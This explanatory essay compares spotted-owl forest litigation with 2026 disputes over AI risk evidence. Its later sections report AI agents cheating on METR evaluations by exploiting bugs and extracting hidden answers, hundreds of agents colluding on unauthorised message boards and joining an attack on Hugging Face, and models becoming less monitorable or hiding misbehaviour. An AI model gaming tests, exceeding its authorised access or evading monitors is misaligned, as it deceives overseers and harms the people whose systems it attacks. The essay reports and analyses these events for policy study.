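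Judge Milan Smith agreed only because the 2005 precedent bound him. He complained that over-broad injunctions had "substantially contributed" to the decimation of the Pacific Northwest's logging industry over the previous two decades. Judge Ferguson replied that Smith had shown only that courts had stopped some logging and that the industry was declining, not that one had caused the other. The period Smith described included the spotted owl injunctions, though he did not name the owl in this passage.

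### *Lands Council v. McNair*

Eleven Ninth Circuit judges reheard the case, *The Lands Council v. McNair*, and in July 2008 they unanimously refused to block the project. Their opinion describes a plan to log selectively on 3,829 acres, partly to restore the open stands that had grown there before fire suppression and earlier logging.

Smith wrote for the court this time. He said the environmental groups wanted the judges "to act as a panel of scientists" who would choose between studies and tell the agency how to test its hypotheses. The court overruled *Ecology Center* and held that the Forest Service could decide how to show that wildlife would remain viable, and could rely on studies it considered reliable unless the record plainly showed a clear error.

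The judges also decided that an impact statement did not have to discuss every uncertainty, because experts in every field routinely disagree. But the agency still had to respond when outside parties raised significant uncertainties and gave reasonable support for them. *The Lands Council v. McNair*, a case summary from AASHTO, an association of state transportation officials, quotes this exception.

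This exception would probably have covered Dwyer's 1992 case, in which the Forest Service had barely responded to Anderson and Burnham's findings. So Dwyer could have reached the same conclusion about the impact statement under the 2008 rule.

The injunctions might have been harder to justify after the court refused to presume that environmental harm always outweighs other harms. Judge Frye, who had followed a more favourable precedent in 1992, would at least have had to explain more carefully why the owl's interests outweighed those of the mills and counties.

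The owl cases are legally connected to *McNair* because the judges in *McNair* cut back a rule on uncertainty that an earlier panel had supported with an owl decision. The connection is weaker for the demand for field evidence, which came from the 2005 decisions. Dwyer and Frye had mainly faulted agencies for failing to address evidence they already had.

*Ninth Circuit Overrules Ecology Center*, a legal commentary published the week after the decision, predicted that judges would defer somewhat more to agencies. Blumm and Hall found that judges did so in some cases but not others.

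Judges deferred to the Forest Service in one case about the spotted owl itself. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit allowed the Five Buttes Project in Oregon, which included commercial logging in a reserve for old forest. The forest plan permitted this only if it would "clearly result in greater assurance of long-term maintenance of habitat". The Forest Service argued that logging would reduce the risk of a catastrophic fire, and supported its decision with a 23-page analysis of owl habitat. A district judge had ruled against the agency, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in another opinion by Smith. The question was close to the one fire ecologists dispute about thinning, and the court left it to the agency to decide.

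The same year, however, another panel stopped a land exchange for a copper mine in Arizona because the government had assumed, without analysis, that mining would be the same with or without the exchange. In 2012, a Montana judge ruled against the Forest Service for ignoring its own scientists' advice on how to measure the effects of roads on elk. He later withdrew the ruling because a fire had burned the site and the agency had dropped the project. His reasoning still resembled that of the owl cases, in which agencies had been most vulnerable when their own biologists disagreed with them.

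Blumm had defended the owl rulings in 1991 and was not neutral about deference. But he and Hall thought much depended on which judges heard a case, and they included an appendix to help lawyers guess which side a judge would take.

### The 2012 planning rule

The viability regulation had never required a formal viability analysis, and in practice the courts did not require one either. According to Schultz, most national forests assessed their indicator species by measuring habitat rather than counting animals. In a 1996 case, judges held that the regulation did not necessarily forbid this.

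In 2000 the Clinton administration, advised by a second committee of scientists, issued the first rule meant to replace the 1982 regulation. It was stricter, extending the viability requirement from vertebrates to all plants and animals. The Bush administration considered this rule too costly and complex, and no forest ever used it to write a plan. The administration's own rules of 2005 and 2008 relied entirely on protecting ecosystems, with no separate planning or monitoring for individual species. A federal court in California struck down both on procedural grounds, so the Forest Service kept planning under the 1982 regulation.

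The Obama administration's replacement, the U.S. Forest Service's *National Forest System Land Management Planning* (2012), combined the two approaches. Managers first protect or restore ecosystems, which the agency expects to be enough for most species. They then add measures for particular species that need more.

| | 1982 regulation | 2012 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Species that plans must keep viable | All existing native vertebrates | Plants and animals whose long-term survival in the area is of "substantial concern" |
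| Species listed under the Endangered Species Act | Covered if they are native vertebrates | Plans must contribute to their recovery |
| Limits on the duty | No explicit exception | An exception where the land or the agency's authority cannot support a viable population |
| Monitoring | Population trends of indicator species | Selected "focal species", with population counts optional |

The second row matters most for the spotted owl. The 2012 rule exempts listed species from the viability requirement, much as the Forest Service had unsuccessfully argued before Judge Dwyer in 1991. The agency reasoned that a listed species may not have a viable population to maintain, and that a single forest can rarely bring about its recovery. The rule's duty to help listed species recover still goes further than the Endangered Species Act's ban on jeopardising them.

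The exception in the third row could matter for other species. The agency's examples of circumstances beyond its control include invasive species and animals failing to occupy suitable habitat. Managers could therefore accept that a competitor will keep a species from remaining viable in their forest, but they would have to document this and still help maintain the species across its wider range.

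The sources do not show that the owl cases caused these changes. Schultz links the 1982 regulation to the owl litigation, but links the wording of the 2012 rule to the U.S. Forest Service's desire to avoid another defeat like those over the 2005 and 2008 rules. The agency gave cost, delay and outdated science as its main reasons. It also acknowledged public fears of "endless litigation" and said indicator species had caused much of the legal debate. But it kept a viability requirement and extended it to some plants and invertebrates, which suggests that avoiding lawsuits was not its only aim.

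Schultz and three co-authors, including Barry Noon, who had helped write the 1990 owl plan, thought the new rule gave officials too much discretion and relied too heavily on habitat. Vegetation is easy to map, but it may be a poor guide to where animals live. They cited a review that found habitat models made enough errors "to call into question any management decisions" based on them.

They wanted the agency to monitor populations directly and to set trigger points in advance, so that a large enough decline would force a review of forest management. They also argued that direct monitoring had become cheaper. Field crews can survey many sites for calls, tracks, hair or droppings and estimate the share of sites a species occupies, without catching and marking animals. Lande used the same kind of figure for his threshold, and it doesn't require an estimate of lambda.

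The obstacles to monitoring were partly political. Money spent on it could not go to projects that produced timber or jobs, and the results might show that the agency's own logging was harming wildlife.

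## AI risk research as evidence in regulatory fights

The Forest Service decided how closely to monitor the harm from its own logging. AI companies have even more control over the evidence about their products. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article calling for stricter oversight, Hatheway (2026) wrote that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the labs that build them. Outsiders usually need a company's permission to study its newest models closely.

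METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has worked on those terms with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2026 members of Congress used METR's findings in letters and hearings. One of its measurements that year shows how much a result can depend on a single choice by the analyst.

### How long a task could GPT-5.6 Sol do?

The measure, called the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Testers estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, judged by how long each would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

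In June 2026, METR reported that it had trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval |
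|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

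An invented example shows how the estimates can end up so far apart. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 10 | 4 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 85 percent on the shortest tasks to 30 percent on the longest, and a curve fitted to the results drops to 50 percent at a task length of about 6 hours. Without the cheating attempts, the model succeeds in 6 of 10 tries at the longest tasks, and the curve drops to 50 percent at about 28 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on both 4-hour and 16-hour tasks. The curve is then so flat that it doesn't reach 50 percent until well past 1,000 hours, although nobody has tested the model on tasks longer than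 16 hours.

The scoring matters so much here because most of the cheating happened on the longest tasks, which most affect the estimate of where the curve crosses 50 percent. METR had a similar problem when it left out the cheating attempts, because it then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

### Scoring cheats and counting owls

The owl models had a weakness similar to the one in METR's work, although METR did not compare its work with conservation biology. Lande's estimate of the owl population's growth rate depended heavily on how long he assumed adults lived, and he had little data to check that assumption.

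Field crews could measure the owl's lifespan by banding more birds, but more tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would not tell METR how to score a cheating attempt, because the right score depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants to give the model a week of programming work needs to know how much it can do without cheating. An official worried about hacking may care more that the model found a way into hidden files.

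Part of the problem is factual, though, because a cheating attempt does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Owl researchers had the same difficulty with birds that left a study area. Counting those birds as dead made survival look too low, and treating every cheating attempt as a failure may likewise make 11.3 hours too low as a measure of honest ability. Testers could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the bugs and rerunning the same tasks.

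METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating, so it could not be accused of choosing one to get a convenient answer. Owl researchers proposed agreeing on the analysis in advance for the same reason. METR also published the results of the other two methods, so readers could see how much the rule affected the result.

METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not allow OpenAI to automate AI research fully. Because METR had no reliable time horizon for the model, it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores. That was a reasonable judgement, but a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it, and OpenAI had supplied the other scores itself.

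OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said they had informally agreed to check only for confidential information, and that their review had not changed its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on nonpublic information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In 1987, managers at the Fish and Wildlife Service rewrote the conclusions of their biologists' owl report. There is no evidence that OpenAI did the same to METR, but the public has to rely on METR's word.

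In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that AI agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). An agent is an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than one working day, though the interval around that estimate starts at five hours. Painter may also have had newer models in mind. His broad statement is much easier to defend than any of the three estimates.

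### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The Senate hearing was mainly about an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote, and that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment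 from OpenAI.

Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It left out the questions a regulator would most want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate.

Members of Congress used the report and also criticized it. In a letter to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Representative Greg Casar (2026) cited its findings to show that the attack was far larger than the company had first disclosed. He also complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and that they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. He cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned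 German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

A limited investigation can still show that at least 700 agents took part, since finding more agents in the missing weeks could only raise the total. The findings about why the agents joined are less secure, because agents may have behaved differently at other times.

The investigators had already conceded most of the criticism. Before either letter, Greenblatt had noted that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the breach of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. METR also wanted more thorough investigations, which would search a model's training for the causes of misbehaviour and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

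The timber industry attacked owl research that threatened its business, whereas the critics of the AI research were lawmakers who wanted more regulation and thought the researchers had seen too little. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at the hearing who worried about restricting AI mostly talked about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that China would not pause if the United States did, an argument a senator could accept without disputing anything in the METR report.

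### What OpenAI's own monitoring showed

As in the owl cases, some of the most damaging evidence came from inside the organisation. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let its evaluations continue both times.

This also weakens an argument in METR's June evaluation. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which its models misbehaved, and METR found it reassuring that the company had caught them, since this suggested it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. The events of July show that a company can notice a problem and still fail to stop it. In METR's defence, its June tests mainly measured ability, and the attack mainly involved a different, internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

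METR also wrote that it might worry more if future models showed less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. This makes the evidence hard to use in a regulatory dispute, since either frequent or rare misbehaviour could be a warning sign. METR said outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a safe model from one that had got better at evading detection.

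In the owl dispute, Congress could turn to the General Accounting Office to investigate. In 2026, lawmakers were still trying to get OpenAI's records. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hawley also said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

### Evidence that goes out of date

AI researchers may find that the system they studied is no longer the relevant one. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, ten weeks after METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and eight days after the Hugging Face report. Lande's draft had been public for almost four years when Judge Frye ruled on the Bureau of Land Management's timber plans, but the species he had studied was still the one in dispute.

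Future systems may also be harder to study. The July investigators worked out the agents' motives partly from their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told senators that a year earlier researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in language people could not fully understand. He said no reliable technical solution existed yet.

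Older findings still have some use. If several generations of models cheat on tests, regulators have reason to expect the next one to cheat as well. But they would need new tests to find out how often it cheats, and to set rules that depend on how capable it is.

### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Research on AI risk also came up in a federal lawsuit in California, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its promises to remain a nonprofit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness on AI safety. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude his testimony.

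Federal judges must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the evidence. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of Russell's four opinions. He could testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the dangers. OpenAI had argued that the opinion about incentives was based on "nothing more than Russell's say-so". The judge disagreed, citing Russell's nearly fifty years of research and evidence of huge private investment in AI.

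The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and OpenAI objected that he had not analysed them himself. Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. The judge ruled that an expert cannot simply repeat what others have said, and that unsupported probabilities were likely to prejudice the jury.

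The main problem with Russell's numbers was that he could not defend them as his own work. Opponents could question each assumption behind Lande's 21 percent threshold, but a lawyer cross-examining Russell about someone else's extinction estimate would have had much less to question him about. The ruling does not mean that the risk is small or that no expert could give a court a credible estimate of it.

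Some of the owl evidence, such as the 1990 committee's 12-mile limit between reserves, might also have been hard to defend before a jury. But judges in the owl cases were reviewing agency decisions, and they generally let agencies rely on expert judgement if the agencies explained their reasons.

Russell testified in May at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He described dangers including discrimination, job losses and misinformation, and warned that the race to build human-level AI was a threat. The judge had told lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) noted that his testimony, while it could explain why OpenAI's promises mattered, did not answer the central legal question of whether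 the company had broken them.

Politicians can use extinction estimates without meeting a court's standards. In September, Hawley wrote to Altman that three researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Three weeks later, he said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He proposed making companies liable for the damage their AI agents cause, which would not require settling that question.

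### What would a court have to decide?

The viability regulation let judges act on a forecast, before the owls had disappeared. AI developers faced few duties of this kind in 2026. At the Senate hearing, Blumenthal dismissed a safety pledge that the White House called "morally binding", because companies could stop following it.

Some states had passed laws of their own. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three of these laws cited recent reports of AI agents that planned how to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this behaviour a "warning shot". Reports like these can show that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, but not how likely a catastrophe is. At a New York City Council hearing in October, officials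 pressed AI companies on whether they could quantify that risk, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

A law with a numerical limit would create its own disputes. Suppose a state required special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but not under the other two scoring methods. Lawyers would argue about how to score a cheating attempt, much as they argued about owl survival. A legislature could avoid some of these disputes by specifying the scoring rule, but developers might then train their models to do well under that rule without making them safer.

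On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. The group asked a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The court will not need to estimate the risk of human extinction, just as a court applying Section 318 only had to check whether a timber sale fell inside a protected area.

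Even this case may be difficult, because many computer-crime laws depend on what a person intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that proving human intent is hard when an autonomous system does the damage. He asked them to consider strict liability, which can hold a company responsible without fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

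Hawley expected liability to make companies more careful in training their agents. That is plausible for a hacked company or a hospital shutdown, where a court can estimate the damage and order the developer to pay. Liability would help much less against the catastrophe that Russell was not allowed to describe, because it might leave no one alive to sue. The Dawson panel had similarly argued that no later payment could replace old forest within a lifetime.
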